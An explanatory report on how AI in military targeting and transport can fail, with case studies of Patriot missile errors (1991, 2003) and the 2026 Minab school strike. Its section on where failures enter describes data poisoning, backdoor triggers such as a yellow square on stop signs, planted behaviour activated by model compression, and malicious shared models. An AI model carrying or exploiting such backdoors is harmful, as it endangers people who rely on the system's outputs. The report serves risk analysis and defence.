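# How AI systems in military operations and transport could fail through flaws, malicious code or manipulation

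## Where AI is used in military operations and transport, and how it can be corrupted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people use judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or deciding which of two trains should wait. Most current AI uses machine learning, in which engineers run a program over many examples and adjust it automatically until its answers fit them, rather than writing out every rule. The result is called a model. Armed forces and transport operators now build models into *safety-critical systems*, meaning systems whose failure can kill people or cause serious physical damage, such as railway signalling.

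An AI system can fail by accident or because someone causes it to. A *flaw* is an unintended error in software, data, design or procedure, such as a map that still shows a demolished bridge. *Malicious code*, or malware, is software that someone places in a system to act against its owner or user, such as a program hidden in a routine update that disables a truck's brakes. *Manipulation* means deliberately feeding a system false or crafted data, in training or in use, so that it behaves wrongly. For example, someone can alter a road sign so that a passing car misidentifies it, without changing the car's software.

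### Present uses

Satellites and drones collect far more pictures than analysts can look at. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets such pictures for the US government, therefore runs image-recognition software on an image before a person studies it, as one of its admirals explains in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The agency also circulates intelligence reports that no analyst has worked on. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, these reports are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and reach the highest levels of government.

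Other models work on text. In Ukraine, a platform named Griselda transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian communications, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The Pentagon's chatbot portal had more than 2 million users in a single week of September 2026, according to an official count reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The US military relies on the Maven Smart System to combine many data feeds and propose targets. Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

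Weapons that engage targets on their own are still a small share of the total. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, described full autonomy as an aspiration and found most progress in partial autonomy, such as software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target its operator has picked. According to CSIS figures reported by The Decoder, such guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because the drone no longer needs a steady radio link. More recently, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe wrote in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without an operator after launch, and that examples Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer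 had the communications equipment an operator would need. Ukraine says it has used a comparable drone in Crimea but has not mass-produced it.

Driverless taxis are the most visible use of AI on the roads. Waymo, the largest US operator, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it needs to perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as pulling over with its hazard lights on. This works well for one car but much less well when a fleet does it at once, as happened in San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026.

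Railways use AI more cautiously. The German network operator DB InfraGO has introduced a scheduling assistant in four busy regions. Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology* says the assistant produces new recommendations every minute, while dispatchers keep the final decision and the safety check. This is a *decision support system*, software that gathers information and recommends actions to a human who decides. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence* describes another German project that goes beyond advice. Its engineers train traffic-management software by trial and error in a simulated railway, and they plan to let it control trains on the main line of Stuttgart's city railway from 2029. Adaptive traffic lights apply a simpler version of the same idea to roads, changing their timing as sensors count cars.

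Military operations and transport both depend on navigation. Ships, aircraft, cars and drones all find their position largely from satellite signals. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* reports from Ukraine that drone makers are turning to AI that steers by camera where an enemy jams those signals. Some institutions also serve both. Frank Whitworth, as director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the agency's mission comes down to targeting, warning and safety of navigation.

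### Where a failure can enter

A model that marks military vehicles in satellite photographs, of the general kind NGA uses, can be corrupted at several points between its first data and the person who acts on its output. Two guides help identify these openings. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) traces the weak points of AI systems from the viewpoint of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts known attacks into eleven types and lists the access each requires. The openings described below exist in almost any such model, and neither guide implies that anyone has used them against NGA.

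**Data collection.** The model needs photographs in which someone has marked the vehicles. Maven's image recognition learned from millions of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Labelling on that scale is expensive, so many organisations buy or download data made by others. A flaw enters when a tired annotator marks a school bus as a troop carrier, or when the collection contains no pictures of snow. In *data poisoning*, an attacker deliberately inserts harmful examples into the data a model learns from, for instance by labelling a few hundred missile launchers as farm machinery. The attacker needs only a way to get examples into the collection, not access to the finished model. NGA also feeds its analysts' observations back into its AI systems. This should improve the model, but it could also preserve a mistake if an analyst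 lets a wrong marking through and it returns as a training example.

During training, engineers adjust the model until it reproduces the labels in its training data. A programming bug or malicious code on the training computers can corrupt this step. Poisoned data can also leave a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In an experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model recognised ordinary stop signs but classified them as speed limit signs when they carried a small yellow square.

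**Software supply.** Most teams build partly on libraries and half-finished models that they download, and some common file formats let a model file run code as it loads. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and others were found there a year later. Attackers can also exploit the process of shrinking a model to fit the small computer in a drone or car, which engineers do by storing its numbers less precisely. In several experiments, shrinking the model triggered a planted behaviour, so tests on the full-size version could have missed it.

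After an AI model is deployed, its accuracy can fall as conditions diverge from its training data, for example when an army repaints its trucks. Engineers call this drift. They correct it by retraining the model on new data, which gives attackers another chance to poison the data. An operator who doesn't verify the origin of an update may also install malicious code with it.

**Live input.** An *adversarial input* is an object, image or text crafted to make a trained model give a wrong output. In the standard example, researchers added noise too faint for people to see to a photograph of a school bus, and a model classified it as an ostrich. *Spoofing* means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real, such as a false satellite position. The model might then recognise a truck correctly while the system plots it on the wrong street. A dirty lens can do similar harm without an attacker.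 Text input is also vulnerable. The Pentagon's chatbot portal checks answers against stored Google search results, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members feared this could corrupt the portal's data.

Some of these attacks are more practical than others. Smith and Ingram argue that many adversarial inputs from the academic literature may fail outside the laboratory, and that an intruder with network access can often do more by tampering with the model or its data directly. If they are right, ordinary computer security matters at least as much as defending against adversarial inputs.

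**Human approval.** The last step is approval by a person. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Whitworth similarly told Breaking Defense that a human may need to double-check the output of NGA's models when it is used for targeting, warning or navigation safety. *Automation bias* can weaken this check. It is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when an analyst approves a marked vehicle without opening the photograph. Speed makes this worse. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Pentagon figure in Harper, or about one every four minutes, day and night. Many people shared that work, and the figure does not show how long anyone examined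 a given target, but such a pace leaves little time to reconsider.

A careful analyst who opens the photograph and compares it with a map can still miss an error if the map and the model both draw on the same outdated database. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several units or checks fail together because they share a component, a data source or an error. Combining systems makes such failures more likely, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports the Pentagon AI chief's statement that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. In a *cascading failure*, by contrast, one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail in turn. A mild example is a train delay at a busy station, where even a small delay can spread to several lines, as the German Aerospace Center (DLR) notes in *Robust Train Routing Optimization for Railway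 Stations* (2026).

### Why inspection and testing can miss it

A reviewer can find the rules in ordinary code. If a program brakes for any obstacle closer than 30 metres, the number 30 appears in some line, and the reviewer can ask who put it there. A learned model's behaviour instead comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and usually no single number represents "truck", let alone "ignore trucks with a yellow square". Specialists have tools for probing these numbers, but none can guarantee that a large model has no hidden behaviour.

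Engineers can test only a sample of the possible inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image-recognition models, contains 150,528 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which allows more than 10^360,000 different images. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, but an attacker can still use them.

The usual summary of a test is an average, and averages hide rare events. Let *p* be the share of inputs that contain a trigger or an unusual condition, *e* the error rate on normal inputs and *t* the error rate on the unusual ones. The overall error rate is then

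E = (1 − p) × e + p × t

If a model errs on 1% of normal images and on every image with the trigger, and the trigger appears once in 100,000 images, the overall error rate rises from 1% to about 1.001%, which nobody would notice. A test of 10,000 images has only about a one in ten chance of containing the trigger. Even if the model passed such a test without an error, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below roughly 0.03%, and only for images drawn in the same way as the test images.

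This is somewhat reassuring if a rare condition stays rare. It offers no reassurance against an attacker, who decides when the trigger appears, and at that moment *p* is 1. Rare natural conditions can also affect many vehicles at once, as when fog covers a whole city.

### Yampolskiy's taxonomy

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts these failures by what made the system dangerous and whether this happened before or after deployment (its release into use). He combines four causes with these two stages to get eight pathways, lettered a to h.

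| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) An insider sabotages the software, or someone supplies wrong training data | (b) An attacker hacks the system, infects it with a virus or feeds it false information |
| By mistake | (c) Designers leave bugs in the code or specify the wrong goal | (d) Undetected bugs surface, or the system misreads a command |
| Environment | (e) People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source | (f) A cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect flips a bit in memory |
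| Independently | (g) A self-improving system develops dangerous traits as it grows | (h) A self-improving system becomes dangerous after reaching advanced ability |

Malicious code belongs in (a) or (b), depending on when it arrives. Manipulation divides the same way, with data poisoning in (a) and spoofing and adversarial inputs in (b). Flaws make up (c) and (d). A bit flipped by a physical accident belongs in (f), though a design that lets one flipped bit cause a disaster is also flawed. If someone flips bits in a computer's memory deliberately, as in the Rowhammer attack that Kiribuchi and colleagues include, the event belongs in (b). Flaws, malicious code and manipulation can all occur without the AI changing itself, which is the case the bottom row covers.

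Yampolskiy wrote largely about future machines far more capable than people, and some of his examples are exotic, such as an AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal. But his grid is still useful, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used it as the starting framework for its own classification of causes. His point about drones also remains relevant. In 2015, about ten years before the V2U appeared, he observed that the human who approved each lethal strike was there for logistical reasons, and that militaries could remove this limit at any time.

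The grid is imperfect because real failures seldom fit a single cell. An unnoticed bug from (c) may let an attacker in at (b), and Yampolskiy concedes that most problems fit several categories. He also considers deliberate corruption the most dangerous pathway, since a hostile designer can build in every other kind of fault. This ranking is based on the worst case, so deliberate corruption may not be the most likely way for people to die.

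### What is hypothetical about the danger

The fear is that somebody corrupts a model, the error gets past the human check and perhaps into other systems, and people die. Most of these steps have happened or been shown in experiments, but only separately. Malicious models have appeared on public sites, and robotaxis in the same fleet have stopped at the same time. Backdoors and the school bus that a model misclassified as an ostrich come from experiments. The complete chain, from a corrupted model to a disaster across both military operations and transport, is still conjecture.

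The two accounts closest to the subject, a survey by Smith and Ingram and a Salon article by McAuliffe, describe no deaths caused by the deliberate corruption of a learned model. The real attacks in the survey ran hostile code or stole data such as user names and system files, and it reports no deaths from them. McAuliffe describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Human operators had chosen the station and onboard software had picked the exact aim point, but McAuliffe gives no sign that anyone had tampered with the software, and the drone apparently did what its users wanted. Neither work is based on a search of accident databases or classified files, and an army that lost people to a poisoned model would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

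## Patriot missile batteries: errors in an automated weapon, 1991 and 2003

Accidental errors in automated weapons have a clear record of killing people, unlike deliberate corruption of a learned model. The best-documented cases involve the Patriot, a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

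The Patriot of those years did not use machine learning; programmers wrote its rules and set every threshold by hand. It is still a useful precedent because its crews, much like people who supervise a learned model today, had very little time to disagree with a computer's classification of an object. Its failures are also unusually easy to study. Several official inquiries published their findings, and because the rules were written down, auditors could trace the 1991 failure to particular machine instructions.

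### How a battery finds and engages a target

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The radar sends out pulses and picks up their reflections from objects. The computer compares each object's speed, height and path with stored criteria and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's signal). The crew sees this classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

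The battery can also query an object by radio, using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may not answer, but the Patriot's criteria treated the lack of an answer as one sign of a hostile missile.

To track a ballistic missile, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and processes only the radar returns from that small region, called the *range gate*. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a target. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system cannot track the missile.

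In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that in this mode the crew can still abort a missile in flight but otherwise has few chances to intervene. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been little friendly traffic to hit. The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode, but that changed in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

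### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran. The battery defending the nearby air base had been running for more than 100 hours, and its range gate had drifted so far that the battery could not track the Scud and never fired.

The cause was a rounding error. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100...), just as one third is in decimal. The computer had 24 bits to store it in and cut off the rest. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. This gives:

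Error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

Ticks in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

Accumulated error ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated that a timing error of a third of a second shifted the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be nearer 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, or about 137 metres, which took about 20 hours.

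Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are slow by the same amount, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. The error remained because programmers had only partly updated the software. When they adapted it to fast missiles, they wrote a more accurate time conversion but inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole accumulated error went into the prediction.

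The Army had two weeks' warning of the fault. On 11 February the office in charge of Patriot software received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. Officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but did not, because they assumed that nobody else ran a battery for so long. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the battery, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software had to travel by air and road through a war zone, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

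The clock error removed any chance of an interception, but a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The two aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery made the opposite mistake and shot down a friendly aircraft. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system showed it to the crew as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

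The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met these criteria. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

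Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone had checked the target again. This precaution failed on 2 April, when two batteries and their command centre mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile, according to the military summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each unit's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile. The Patriot missiles killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

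Accounts of the final order differ. In the military summary, the command centre ordered two launches. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that, having forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. With a target already on the system, making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. Hawley adds that the target was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, not a missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. If the same interference caused both batteries' reports, their agreement was a common-cause failure and the second report did not confirm the first.

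### Why a very small error rate was enough

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, still judged the Patriot a substantial success at missile defence in 2003. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The batteries engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties near roughly 60 batteries, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile.

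Suppose that every battery had every sortie in view once. That gives N = 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. This is an assumption. Many flights never came near most batteries, which makes the figure too high, but a battery may also assess the same flight repeatedly, which makes it too low. The board itself put the possible observations "in the millions". If *q* is the chance of a wrongful engagement per observation and *H* is the number of hostile missiles engaged, then

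Expected wrongful engagements = N × q

Share of all engagements aimed at friends = (N × q) / (N × q + H)

The error rates in the first column below are also assumptions, chosen for illustration.

| Assumed error rate per observation | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one | Share of engagements aimed at friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | nearly 100% | 73% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% | 21% |
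| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% | 0.3% |

In reality, nine engagements were correct and two, or 18% of the total, were against friendly aircraft. On these assumptions, that matches an error rate of about 0.8 in a million. Most people would call such a classifier excellent, but its share of wrongful engagements was still high because there were so few enemy targets in the sky. The third column also assumes that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, since a Tornado with a dead transponder cannot identify itself to any battery it passes. Clustering leaves the expected number of errors unchanged but makes a war with no incidents more likely, which can give a false impression of safety.

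The number of batteries is also disputed. The U.S. Army (2004) gives 54 rather than about 60, but using 54 lowers the expected number in the second row only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.2.

### Automation, training, equipment or doctrine

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation of the Tornado shooting blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew. Other findings also make a good case for blaming the equipment. The British board agreed that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it.

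But if Hawley is right about the false missile, better IFF would probably not have saved the F/A-18, because a transponder cannot correct a track that doesn't correspond to an aircraft. The physicist Theodore Postol, a long-standing critic of the Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since Iraq's air force was grounded. That is true, but a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have stopped the crews, because they believed they were firing at missiles.

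According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing blamed training because the Army had spent 12 years preparing Patriot officers mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated. The British board reached a similar conclusion and added that crews learned to engage early and trust the system. It also faulted the rules for firing in self-defence and flight routes planned without regard to where the Patriots were.

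Hawley accepts most of this but thinks the deeper problem is the job that automation leaves to people. Crews must watch a system that is nearly always right and, after hours of boredom, spot the rare case where it is wrong, which predictably leads to automation bias. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, and even good training may not make people reliable at this kind of watching. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, before the 2003 errors.

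Hawley's explanation accounts for the two shootings together better than the others do, but the other faults still matter. Reliable IFF and narrower criteria lower *q*, and the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board proposed lower N. Not every mistake required automation. In a third incident that spring, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

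The board mainly recommended giving operators more control. But waiting for an operator's decision may let a real missile through, and Dhahran shows how much harm that can do. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the war, because ballistic missiles usually arrive before anyone can ask for permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

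The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that similar errors still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

### The current US rule

The Pentagon's rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Before fielding a weapon, the military must verify its hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. After a change to the system, engineers must check that its safety features still work. Controls must be understandable to trained operators and show the system's state.

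These requirements address the Patriot's past failures fairly well. Retesting might have exposed the partly installed clock fix, and a clear display might have shown the officer in 2003 that the batteries were in automatic mode. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attack. That exemption would seem to cover a Patriot guarding an air base.

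Rare errors are hard to test for, whatever a directive requires. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon wrongly engages friendly forces less than once in a million observations, testers need about three million trials without an error, and only a simulation can run that many.

Friendly fire from air defences has continued. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely, according to a US Central Command statement quoted in Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. During the 2026 war with Iran, apparent friendly fire brought down three American F-15s, whose crews also survived, according to a Central Command report relayed by the news site The Gentle Light. These brief accounts show that crowded skies are still dangerous for friendly aircraft, but they do not establish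 that automation was to blame.

The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement. The Pentagon had quietly revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Patriot crews had a similar role in automatic mode, and Hawley found that people do this kind of monitoring badly. CSIS also argues for treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which could extend the directive's tests to programs that only draw up lists of targets.

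## The 2026 school strike in Minab: outdated records in AI-assisted targeting

The Maven Smart System draws up target lists. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, US forces using Maven to plan their attacks fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at a compound in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The missiles destroyed an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still described the building as part of a naval base, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years. Nobody has produced evidence of tampering. The error lay in data and procedure, and errors of this kind are much older than AI. The main dispute is over how much the AI contributed.

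The evidence is weaker than for the Patriot shootings. The Pentagon had apparently still not published its investigation as of early December 2026, so most of what is publicly known about the American side comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

### From naval compound to school

In 2013, the school's building stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite wing of Iran's military. By 2016, it had its own fence and entrances. The change was easy to see from above. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues of The New York Times reviewed satellite images showing that the watchtowers were gone, a painted sports field had been added and the walls were now blue and pink. The school also had a website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times.

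At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

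The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. Each potential target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. According to a Washington Post source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the agency responsible for the Minab site's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American operations in the Middle East.

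The Pentagon is replacing MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work, but the project is years late and both systems are in use. GAO found in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs", yet the targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats it as the authoritative source, as the Los Angeles Times reported. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

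Updating these records takes a long time. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, US intelligence agencies began updating the records of several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Iran's navy received less attention. Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

### Preparing more than 1,000 targets

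Maven's data feeds include satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. The software also classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for them, according to Military Times. While planning the attack on Iran, US staff used it to suggest targets, produce their coordinates and rank them by importance.

Part of this work ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while Barnes and colleagues write that it did not create targets directly but helped identify points of interest. The Pentagon later planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The plan followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use that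 had begun before the strike.

Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving planners only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list. With Maven, they did much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg.

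Analysts could not update every record in time. They started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to CNN's sources as relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order makes some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but the people inside a building can also change completely while its coordinates stay the same.

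The target-development software attached warnings to old records. A senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could join the strike list, according to Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the network's report. Commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the one in Minab. Two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency".

The target also passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, military lawyers and commanders. A three-star officer usually gives final approval, but nobody has publicly established who approved this target. US doctrine also includes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step before the opening day of a campaign. CENTCOM did review targets before the war, but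 it is unclear whether it used target vetting, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A fairly recent photograph might have been enough to identify the school, since images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

### The strike and the number of dead

The strike happened on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but one father told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawks on the school, while the Associated Press could not establish how many missiles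 hit it. Other munitions hit the neighbouring base.

Counts of the dead also differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, spent months matching names to public records. SAN, a US news site, reports Amnesty International's count alongside one from Iranian state media. Press TV's *Protest performance 'Remember Minab' held in Tehran* (2026) gives a later Iranian figure.

| Origin of the figure | Dead | Children among them |
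|---|---|---|
| Airwars, victims identified by name | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, estimated range | 157–168 | not given |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN-backed fact-finding mission | more than 150 | not given |
| Iranian officials, March 2026 | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, as reported in July 2026 | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, November 2026 | 168 | most |

The Airwars figures have the best support. The count of 182 is the sum of 168 children and 14 teachers, but Airwars identified 34 adults, and Press TV gives 168 as the total for children and adults together. Whoever produced the count of 182 may have mistaken that total for the number of children.

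The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the finding. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The strike could therefore have been unlawful even if the attackers honestly mistook the building for a military target.

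### What AI did and did not do

Some of the facts are fairly well established. The label identifying the building as military was years old. According to people briefed on the preliminary inquiry, the Defense Intelligence Agency passed that label to US Central Command, whose officers created the coordinates. US staff used the AI system Maven widely to prepare the campaign, and people approved the targets.

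It is still unclear whether Maven proposed this building. The United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. No one has shown what, if anything, Claude did with the record. Investigators looked into AI models as a possible cause, and in March officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was probably not to blame.

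Outdated records also contributed to a mistaken airstrike in 1999, without any AI involved. The CIA used outdated maps to identify what it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people.

The school in Minab was already mislabeled in the database, and nothing suggests that Maven mistook it for a naval base in an image. Maven's accuracy at identifying objects therefore probably had little to do with the strike. Critics sometimes cite Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but those figures are also old.

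### Five accounts of the failure

In September, Bloomberg reported that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, some CENTCOM staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff apparently trusted the software to perform a check that its maker says was not part of its function.

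Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may well be true, but it is a narrow defence. Users can misunderstand software that works as designed, and whoever trained them then shares the blame.

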